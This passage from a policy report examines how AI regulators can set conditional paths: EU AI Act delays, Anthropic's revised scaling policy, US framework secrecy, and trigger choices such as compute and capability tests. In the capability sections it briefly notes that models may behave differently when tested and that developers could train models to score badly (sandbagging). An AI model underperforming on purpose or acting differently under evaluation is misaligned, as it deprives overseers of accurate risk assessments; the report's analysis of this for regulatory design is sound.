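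Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, rejects the idea of a correction for a different reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" by postponing those demands without changing them. If she is right, the companies that find the rules too expensive now will find them just as expensive in 2027, and will ask for another delay. On the day in May when it welcomed the deal, Bitkom was already calling for lawmakers to postpone further deadlines.

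On balance, the correction explains the new dates for high-risk systems better than a simple loss of nerve does. Enforcing the rules in August 2026 would have punished many firms for the authorities' delays. But even a justified postponement may make companies less confident that the next date will hold. The Deloitte and Littler surveys came before the new dates, so they can't show whether this has happened.

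The proposed condition might have limited the damage if lawmakers had included it in the Act in 2024. The high-risk rules would then have been set to begin a year after certain standards appeared, so the delay in the standards would have moved the date automatically. Firms that had prepared would still have waited longer for their rivals to catch up, but lawmakers would not have broken a promise. Because the Commission proposed the condition so late, it looked like part of the retreat.

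If important standards are still missing in autumn 2027, lawmakers will have to postpone the rules again or apply them to firms that have had little chance to prepare. They could avoid this choice by deciding much earlier, for example that spring, which standards firms can do without.

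## How have AI developers responded to expected, voluntary and undisclosed rules?

To find out how companies respond when they expect a rule, researchers would ideally compare similar companies with different expectations. This is difficult because the companies' managers all read the same news, so one team randomly assigned what managers read.

### An experiment with managers

For *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed US managers online in August 2019. They kept 1,245 of the 2,610 responses, after dropping people who weren't managers, worked at businesses with fewer than 50 employees or said they weren't paying full attention. The managers worked in healthcare, retail or transport.

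The managers all read a short text about AI in business. The control group, a fifth of them, read a version that mentioned concerns such as bias and safety but no law. The other four groups each read about one kind of regulation. All five groups then answered the same questions about their plans. On average, managers planned to use AI in 3.4 business processes in the following year.

| What the managers read about | Planned use of AI, compared with the control group | Share of AI budget spent on strategy |
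| --- | --- | --- |
| A general AI bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act | Fell by 0.55 processes, or about 16% | Rose by 3 points |
| Their own industry's regulator | No clear effect | Rose by 2.2 points |
| Existing laws, such as those on negligence and discrimination | Fell at least as much as for the general bill | Rose by 2.7 points |
| California's new privacy law | Fell, but clearly only after full statistical adjustments | No effect |

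The managers planned to move money into strategy, mainly from staff training and buying AI software, without spending less on AI overall. All four groups also considered safety more important than the control group did. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the version published five years later, reports the same trade-off between concern about ethics and willingness to adopt AI.

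The result for existing laws complicates the interpretation. Those laws applied to the control group too, so the text reminded managers of old rules but gave them no reason to expect a new one. The general bill may also have worked partly by drawing attention to legal risk. Such an effect could fade within days, and the researchers questioned the managers minutes after they had read the text.

Managers may also have reacted to rules that would never have applied to them. The general bill targeted firms with at least $50 million in annual receipts or personal data on more than a million people, but regulation reduced planned AI use most clearly in firms with revenue below $10 million. A regulator that publishes a path for a handful of large developers should therefore prominently state which firms are exempt.

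This is the only randomised evidence here, but it doesn't test forward guidance. The experiment varied which rule managers read about, but not how likely or how distant it was, and most of the texts gave the same year, 2020. The managers were also stating intentions, and most worked for firms that use AI rather than develop it. Researchers could rerun the experiment, telling some managers that a rule starts on a fixed date and others that it starts once a stated condition is met, and then compare the two groups' budgets.

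### How expected rules change companies from within

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. They conclude that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write internal policies, create specialist jobs and set aside money before anyone enforces a rule.

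Staff who want to test a system for bias or document how it works need a budget, and managers often refuse to give them one if the work would delay a launch. A coming law such as the EU AI Act gives these staff an argument that managers and company lawyers already take seriously. They can also point to customer demand and the company's reputation.

In studies before about 2022, testing for unfair bias usually depended on a few committed employees. From 2023, more studies describe regular procedures and dedicated staff. But public concern about AI grew over the same years, so it is unclear how much of the change came from expected rules. Interviews were the most common method, and only two of the 161 studies used a controlled experiment.

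This seems to conflict with the surveys described earlier, in which few European firms felt very prepared for the AI Act. Part of the explanation is that people who agree to an interview about responsible AI often work at companies that already take it seriously. Companies also have reason to make some preparations earlier than others. Appointing someone to be responsible for AI risks costs little and will be necessary whatever the final rule requires, but detailed documentation can sensibly wait for the standards.

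Preparation that takes little effort may achieve little. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork without changing its products. Some studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found firms that formally required bias tests but assigned nobody with the right skills to run them. A regulator that counted new policies and job titles would therefore overestimate the effect of its path.

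The review contains little about the developers of the most capable models. Most of the studies it covers concern older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues list companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic among the subjects that researchers still need to examine. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they have useful knowledge of the industry but are also tied to one of its companies.

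### Britain's promised law

In Britain, the Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech later that month, which sets out the government's programme, ministers said they would seek to legislate but listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law would come within a year and make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. By the end of 2025 the government had not published a bill.

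This was a forecast with no stated condition, no detailed requirements and, after Kyle's year had passed, no date. Developers couldn't budget for it because they didn't know what they would have to do. Open-ended guidance from central banks had no detectable effect on bond traders either, even though traders knew it concerned an interest rate.

Leading developers gave Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, access to some of their models before release. But they had agreed to such testing at a summit in November 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Both commitments came before the election, so the promised law can't explain why this cooperation began.

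Britain's promise of legislation might have helped to keep developers providing access, because a refusal would have strengthened the case for a law. This is hard to test because the same companies were also preparing for EU rules and new US state laws, and there is no way to observe what they would have done without Britain's promise.

### Colorado's unsettled law

Unlike Britain, Colorado had a detailed law with a start date. In May 2024 it adopted broad rules for AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. From 1 February 2026, developers of these systems and the businesses using them would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

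Governor Jared Polis signed the law but published a letter listing his reservations and asking legislators to revise it before it took effect. In June 2024 the state's attorney general, the law's main sponsor in the state senate and Polis told businesses that they intended to change it. Legislators failed to agree on a revision in May 2025 and again in a special session that August, when they moved the start date to 30 June 2026 instead.

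The statute thus set a fixed date, but its own backers had said publicly that the requirements would change. Under the earlier formula for waiting, a business should prepare early only for a requirement it considers likely enough to survive. It might list all its AI systems, since almost any version of the law would require that, but put off detailed assessments of each one.

The EU could blame much of its delay on missing technical standards, but Colorado had less reason to. Its law gave a legal defence to companies that followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, had published one in 2023. The state's politicians mainly disagreed about what the law should require.

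No similar state passed the same law and kept its original effective date, so it is unknown how much harm the uncertainty caused. But officials could have reduced the uncertainty in 2024 by listing which duties they meant to keep and which they wanted to change.

### Anthropic revises its own conditions

Anthropic has published and repeatedly revised its own if-then commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards for models of a given capability. Level 3, for example, covered models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

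The pledge did lead to safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic acted without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold, which is how Karnofsky's proposed buffer is meant to work.

Anthropic also changed the pledge as its models improved:

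| Version | What changed | Anthropic's situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level before it built models at the current one | Still at level 2 |
| May 2025 | The level 3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | About a week before it first applied level 3 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever safeguards weren't ready | Level 3 in use, with higher levels in prospect |

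Anthropic explained the first change by saying that dangerous capabilities don't appear in neat groups, so it would set safeguards for each one separately. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the second change, saying that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. An insider who can steal a model's weights is a serious threat, so the change mattered even if most of the standard stayed the same.

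Anthropic gave three main reasons for the third change: its tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not achieve the strongest security without government help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

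Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, warned in the same article that danger could rise gradually if no fixed threshold sets off an alarm. The condition about leading the race also makes the pledge much harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic can always argue that a rival is level with it.

OpenAI also revised its safety framework in April 2025, allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the general problem that developers can revise their safety commitments "at will".

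Time inconsistency explains part of this history. Anthropic gave up little by promising a pause in 2023, when a pause looked distant. By 2026, pausing would have lost it customers and might not have made anyone safer if its rivals had carried on. But Anthropic had also learned that its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped, and a careful company should respond to that. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed.

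A regulator might keep to its path under the pressures that led Anthropic to change its own, because a regulator can bind competitors too. But it would face the same unclear test results, and officials worried about foreign developers might reason much as Kaplan did.

### The American framework that nobody could read

In 2026 US developers learned that the government was willing to restrict their models, but not what would lead it to do so. After Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June that led to a "voluntary" framework for the most capable models. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, as described in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from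 the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) says the measures required Anthropic to suspend access for foreign users, but the public lost access altogether. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Someone at Amazon had apparently reported a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The models became available again on 1 July.

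OpenAI was more cautious with its next release. On 26 June it showed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Twelve days later the government reportedly cleared a broad release.

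Altman's complaint is good evidence that the request changed what OpenAI did. The Center for American Progress goes further, treating the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat that persuaded OpenAI to comply. The timing makes this plausible, but OpenAI also had other reasons to want good relations with the government. No comparable developer launched a model that month without having seen what happened to Anthropic, so there is no case to compare with OpenAI's.

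Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. However, Techdirt, citing Axios, reported that the White House had invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to an overview. Developers could submit models up to 30 days before release, and officials would test the models' hacking abilities against classified benchmarks. Models with openly published weights would reportedly be exempt.

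*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. The government reached an agreement with it in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in a letter dated 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as an open question which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.

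### What secrecy does to preparation

A developer that can't read the rules may still change how it releases models, as OpenAI did. It can show officials a model early and launch it in stages. But it has much less reason to invest in any particular safeguard.

Suppose a developer is certain it will lose 12 units of money unless it has the one safeguard the government wants, and each possible safeguard costs 4. If it knows which one is required, it spends 4 to avoid losing 12. If five are equally likely, spending 4 on one of them avoids an average loss of only 12/5 = 2.4, and buying all five costs 20 to avoid losing 12. The developer therefore buys none of them, even though it fully believes the threat, and has a strong reason to spend its money on getting to know officials instead.

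Developers can learn something about the government's reaction function from past cases, but they had only one withdrawal and one delayed launch to learn from. Those cases suggest that consulting the government before a launch is wise, but offer little evidence of which test results it would accept. The companies at the White House briefing presumably know more, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals.

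Officials have reason to keep test questions secret, because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. But officials could still publish which models they review, how long a review takes and how a developer can appeal. They could also describe the kind of ability that would lead to a restriction without revealing how they measure it.

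By late June some people in the industry wished for a return to regulation like President Biden's, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Such complaints suggest that some companies would accept more formal rules if the rules were more predictable, but don't prove that secrecy reduced safety spending.

### The rules that developers proposed

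ARI counts Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the developers that have published blueprints for federal legislation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals came before the controls of 12 June, so they can't be responses to those controls or to the finished framework. They may reflect a wider expectation of rules. Several states had already legislated, and the withheld records include a draft executive order from 24 May.

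OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a release, even if the model did badly, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would also be mandatory, but it would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

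OpenAI also wanted federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that the proposal is "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". CAISI would first need agreed ways to measure dangers such as loss of control over a model, and there would have to be outside auditors. If Congress cancelled the state laws before then, developers would be free of the old state duties without a working federal system to replace them.

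A conditional path could prevent this gap by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement was ready. OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published on 15 July, did not take up this idea and again presented the state laws as the groundwork for a national standard.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in 2025 the company supported transparency laws, which could show lawmakers which risks needed stricter rules. By June 2026 he considered the risks clear enough for binding regulation. This resembles a two-step path, but he gives no measurable condition for moving to the second step. A rival could have guessed from Anthropic's 2025 policy statements that the company might later support stricter rules, but not when.

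These proposals are weak evidence of what developers would do under a published path. A company loses little by proposing a law that may never pass, and it has reason to favour rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Khan raises a similar concern about OpenAI's proposal, since audits and tests could make it harder for start-ups to join the leading developers.

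ARI's own plan comes closer to a conditional path. At first, the government would examine every covered developer itself. In the second phase, each developer would also choose an accredited private examiner to examine it. In the third, two private examiners, one of them assigned by the government, would do most of the examining. Each kind of risk would move to the next phase only when an official certified, against fixed criteria, that there were enough accredited examiners. The plan sets no date for this because ARI isn't sure there will ever be enough. If there aren't, the government would continue its own examinations, so developers would gain nothing by delaying the growth of private testing.

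## Which conditions could trigger AI rules reliably?

ARI's plan would move to its next phase once there were enough accredited examiners, a condition that anyone could check against a list. Most conditions that matter for AI are harder to check. A reliable trigger has to pass four tests:

- Outsiders can observe it. If only the developer can see that the condition holds, nobody else knows that the rule should have started.
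- It tracks the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. The Bank of England's unemployment threshold failed a similar test.
- The developer can't easily move it.
- Firms can forecast roughly when it will be met. Otherwise the path gives them no more time to prepare than the notice period does.

These tests overlap with two published lists of criteria. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) ask when a quantity can first be measured, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) suggested adding how closely the quantity tracks risk and how hard it is to circumvent.

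No candidate passes all four tests:

| Trigger | Can outsiders observe it? | Does it track the harm? | Is it hard for the developer to move? | Can firms forecast it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Partly. Whoever runs the data centre can measure it, but that may be the developer | Loosely. A small model that works on a problem for longer can match a large one | Only for developers far above the line | Yes. Developers budget for it before training |
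| Measured capability | Yes, if testers get access to the model | Closely, if the test resembles the dangerous task | Partly. A developer can avoid testing or train the model to do badly | Roughly, with errors of many months |
| Spending on AI | Yes, if the regulator can inspect the accounts | Loosely. It shows who could build dangerous models, not whether they have | Mostly. Splitting up a large company is conspicuous | Yes. Companies plan their budgets |
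| Reported incidents | Only those that somebody reports | Directly, but after the harm | No. A developer can keep quiet | Hardly |
| Finished standards | Yes, if the rule names the documents | No. They show that firms can comply, not that they need to | Partly. Industry can slow the drafting | Partly. Drafts are public, but deadlines slip |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶. Its drafters later added a requirement that training cost at least $100 million, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed compute threshold would eventually have covered ordinary models.

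Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that such thresholds were already failing. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that works through problems step by step before answering. It could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models do better when they use more computing to work out an answer, and that computing happens after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the thresholds of the EU, the UK and the Biden administration and found that none covers computing done after training. In Ansari's example, a capability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts.

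Weil and colleagues reply that training compute still correlates strongly with capability, because when two models have the same thinking time, the one with more training tends to do better. Both sides can be right, since the correlation holds across models in general but a regulator that relies on it will miss some dangerous small models.

Compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 0.2 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data for it. The model exceeds the EU's 10²⁵ threshold only if the operations used to generate the data count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions about training runs that fail and have to restart, and about models that keep learning after release. A regulator can answer all of these questions, but it has to do so in advance and keep the answers up to date.

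The EU has struggled to update even the threshold number, although the Commission can change it without new legislation. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A developer can forecast its own compute very well, but it can't plan around a threshold that everyone expects to change at an unknown date.

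### Measured capability

Of the possible triggers, a test of what a model can do is the most closely tied to the harm. But Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unwise to make regulation depend on such tests, because experts still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Many of these abilities also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if finding a dangerous ability brought a developer under regulation, developers would have a reason not to test for one.

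This last objection is strong if the trigger decides whether a developer faces any regulation at all, but weaker if the trigger applies to a later step in a path. If step 1 of the invented table already requires outside tests, the developer can't avoid the trigger by leaving its models untested. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede in a footnote that a trigger might be reasonable for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities, if lawmakers draft it carefully.

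Testing also needs staff and legal powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time. Models also sometimes behave differently when tested, so a regulator can miss a capability that should have triggered the rule.

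The test has to measure the particular ability that worries the regulator. An overall score is simple and already public, but a high one doesn't guarantee that a model can do real work. The best-known overall score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single number and is produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top the index. Models can also rank differently by subject, so a regulator worried about hacking would learn little from a mathematics score. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software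 engineering.

### How early could a threshold arrive?

The index still helps estimate how wrong a forecast can be. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason step by step came out. The record among models without this ability rose by about 6 points a year.

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a regulator publishes a requirement that takes effect when a model scores 198. Epoch's trend line is at about 170 that day and rising 14 points a year, so developers expect a model to reach 198 in two years, on 1 January 2029. If progress is 50% faster, at 21 points a year, a model reaches 198 in 16 months, and the requirement takes effect on 1 May 2028, eight months earlier than developers expected.

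Because speed enters as a ratio, the wait always shrinks by a third:

| Expected wait | Wait if progress is half as fast again | Threshold arrives early by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 years | 16 months | 8 months |
| 4 years | 2 years 8 months | 16 months |

If progress ran at two thirds of the expected speed, the two-year wait would become three years, and a developer that prepared for the expected date would be a year early. If progress ran faster than expected, the developer could easily be most of a year late.

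An error of this size is plausible. Epoch's trend for the older kind of model, which it fitted with hindsight, gives a score of 150 in about June 2027 when extended from mid-September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, so a forecast from that trend would have been about 22 months too late.

The latest record is also ahead of the trend. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the trend at 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. The trend would not have reached that score until mid-April 2027, about five months later. The score could be an outlier, and Bogaart and colleagues point out that it is a single result.

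Part of the gap may also come from how Epoch calculates the scores. It had just changed its method, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. The published figures for GPT-6 Astra differ by three points, or about two and a half months of progress, since Lee gives 166 and Bogaart and colleagues give 169. Only the higher figure would have met a trigger set at 168. A regulator that used any such index would have to commit to one version and keep it running, even after its maker had moved on to a better one.

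### Company size and spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of particular models. Their sample clause covers a company if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They expect this threshold to need fewer updates than one based on models, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their technology. It also exempts start-ups and means the regulator doesn't have to define when a modified model counts as new.

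Regulating companies would cover dangers that don't show up in any single model's score. A developer might let a foreign government steal its training methods, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models that are dangerous only in combination.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of company size, such as the number of employees. Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by that measure, and a law based on it could miss an influential newcomer like China's DeepSeek while covering large companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. A threshold based on AI spending would exclude those large companies but would still miss a newcomer that spends little. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the leading ones, and say they have no very good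 answer to that problem.

The more basic problem with using a spending threshold in a path is that the largest developers already spend more than $1 billion a year, so the condition would be met on the day the regulator published it. Spending works well for deciding who has to follow a rule, but a capability is better for deciding when the rule starts. Much of the disagreement between the Carnegie paper and supporters of capability triggers disappears if a regulator makes these two decisions separately.

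The number of people who use a model is another measure of size. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed it as an indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. It suits harms that grow with use, such as the failure of a model that many businesses depend on. But nobody knows the number until after release, so it can't trigger a rule requiring tests before release. If the model's weights are published, its developer may never know the number.

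### Reported incidents and finished standards

An incident is the most persuasive evidence that a rule is needed, but it comes after the harm. That may be acceptable for fraud or faulty medical advice, where one case does limited damage and a regulator can learn from the first hundred cases. An incident is a poor trigger for a rule against biological weapons, because a single case could do far more damage.

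The count also depends on people's willingness to report. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Suppose a rule starts after ten serious incidents are reported in a year, but developers report only one in five. Fifty incidents must then happen before the rule starts. If reporting improves to four in five, thirteen are enough, so the rule could start in a year when AI had become safer.

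A trigger based on incident reports would probably discourage developers from reporting, because each report would bring a costly rule closer. Aviation regulators encourage reports by keeping them confidential or limiting the penalties, and an automatic trigger would undermine that approach. A serious incident could instead require the regulator to review the path within, say, 60 days. Developers would still have some reason not to report, but no single report would automatically bring the rule into force.

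The readiness of standards indicates whether firms can reasonably comply. It makes sense as an extra condition for rules that depend on technical detail, if the regulator names the documents in advance, which the EU's rejected condition did not do.

### Staying below the line

A threshold gives developers just above it a reason to move below it. Suppose that complying with a rule costs K, and that using ten times as much training compute is worth V to a developer. If each further tenfold increase is worth the same, a developer that wants to use c operations loses V × log₁₀(c/T) by stopping at the threshold T. It stops there if

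V × log₁₀(c/T) < K.

With V at 50 and K at 4, the developer stops at the threshold only if it had planned to exceed it by less than about 20%. A developer that wanted to use twice the threshold would lose 15 by stopping, which is more than K, so it exceeds the threshold and complies with the rule. This supports Weil and colleagues' view that training compute is difficult to game, but only if the developer has no cheaper substitute. If it can get most of the same capability from a smaller model with more thinking time, V falls and far more developers would gain by staying below the threshold.

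There seems to be no good evidence yet of AI developers keeping a model just under a compute threshold, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish that from ordinary cost-saving. The best evidence from another field is that North Carolina landowners felled their pines before woodpeckers could settle in them. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues point to earlier rules in New York that let companies decide whether they were covered. They cite a 2024 study that found widespread "null compliance", which can leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company is breaking the law or exempt. Those companies didn't have to change their products to avoid the rules, so who decides that a threshold has been crossed matters at least as much as where it is set.

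A developer could also avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one. They also expect such avoidance to be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. This is plausible if the developer splits the research between subsidiaries, but less so if it pays an independent partner to do it.

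### Combining triggers

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and work best as an easy first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. Weil and colleagues also recommend compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests.

How the regulator combines the two indicators matters a great deal. Suppose that each indicator misses one dangerous model in five and wrongly flags one harmless model in ten, and that their errors are unrelated.

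| The rule starts if | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either indicator is met | 4% | 19% |
| Both are met | 36% | 1% |

If only models above a filter get tested, a developer can avoid the rule by escaping either the filter or the test. The filter and the test may also miss the same models, since a small model built to need little training compute could be the kind that the test wasn't designed for.

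A regulator can reduce this risk by setting the filter low, which adds little burden if the next stage is only a test. It can also allow for models that fall below the filter. Under the EU AI Act, a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model that is below the compute threshold, and the Commission can consider other evidence, such as test results or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. This discretion lets the Commission catch models that a formula would miss, but it makes the rule harder to predict. A path could let the regulator use discretion to choose which models to test, but use a fixed number to decide whether the requirement starts.

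### One complete step

The draft below rewrites step 2 of the invented table. It has no escape clause that would let the regulator depart from the step in stated circumstances.

| Part | Draft |
| --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Any developer that, together with companies under common control, spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and any other developer whose model matches a covered developer's model on a set of biology questions |
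| Indicator | Novices using an AI model complete a set of laboratory tasks, with a harmless organism, at least 1.5 times as often as novices with only a search engine |
| Who measures it | Two outside testing firms that the regulator chooses and pays, each January and July, using the model that does best on the biology questions |
| Requirement | Developers may not publish the weights of any model that does as well on the questions as the one in the trial, and must store them under security that would stop a well-funded criminal group |
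| Notice period | None for the ban on publishing, six months for secure storage |
| Backstop date | 1 January 2029 for secure storage of each covered developer's best model, none for the ban on publishing |
| Review | Every March, with a published forecast of when the indicator will be met |

The original step 2 had a ratio of two. Lowering it to 1.5 provides the buffer that Karnofsky recommends, but it also makes the size of the trial important. Suppose 20% of novices with a search engine complete the tasks. With 100 novices in each group, a model that doubles this rate would fall short of 1.5 in about one trial in ten, and a useless model would reach it by luck in about one in twelve. With 400 in each group, both errors fall below 1%. Recruiting 800 volunteers twice a year would be expensive, so the draft puts only one model through the trial and uses the cheap questions to extend the result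 to others.

The regulator pays the testers because a firm that depends on developers for its income has a reason to find their models harmless. The ban on publishing has no backstop because a backstop would stop developers from sharing models that had never been shown to help anyone make a weapon. Secure storage is worth having by 2029 in any case, since it also protects against thieves who want the model for other purposes.

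The yearly forecast matters because six months' notice is too short for a developer that needs 18 months to secure its data centres. If the developer relies on the forecast, it starts work 12 months before the expected trigger and uses the notice period to finish. But if progress is 50% faster than forecast, the trigger arrives after eight months and the requirement applies after 14, four months before the work is finished. To be ready in that case, the developer has to start 18 months before the expected trigger. The regulator should therefore publish an early date for the trigger alongside its central forecast.

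The review could also change the tasks or the ratio, since a laboratory test that is informative in 2027 may be useless by 2029. Weil and colleagues suggest a fixed timetable for such reviews and a clause stating their purpose, so that officials can't stretch a law about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots. In this step, the clause could limit changes to those that make the trial a better measure of help with biological weapons. Any change should take effect only after the next trial, so that officials can't lower the ratio after seeing a result just below it, or raise it to spare a popular model.

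## How tightly should a regulator bind itself?

Developers know from the draft step above what to expect if the regulator follows it, but the draft doesn't prevent the regulator from dropping the step a month later. A commitment device is a law, institution or penalty that would make dropping it difficult or impossible. Governments have several such devices, but all of them also make it harder to drop a requirement that turns out to be a mistake.

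### Laws that wait for a finding

In 1890 the US Congress exempted sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides from import duties. The same law required the president to suspend the exemption for any exporting country whose duties on American goods he found "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", and it set the duties that would then apply. Importers argued that Congress had given the president its power to make law. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the US Supreme Court disagreed. It held that Congress itself had decided what would happen "upon a named contingency", and that the president only had to establish whether the contingency had occurred. Two justices thought the law did give him legislative power.

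Congress could use the same structure for AI by writing all of step 2 into a statute and requiring an official to announce when novices using a model reach the stated ratio in the laboratory trial. How tightly this binds the official depends on what the official has to find. A president who didn't want a trade dispute in 1892 could have found the foreign duties reasonable, but a published ratio of 1.5 leaves much less room for judgement. The statute would also have to require the trial, because without one the official would have no result to announce.

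American courts now allow Congress to delegate much more than this. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six of the nine Supreme Court justices upheld a telephone subsidy fund whose size Congress had left to an agency. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle", which means a general policy and limits on the agency's authority. The Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much, both in 1935, according to a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, also called *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

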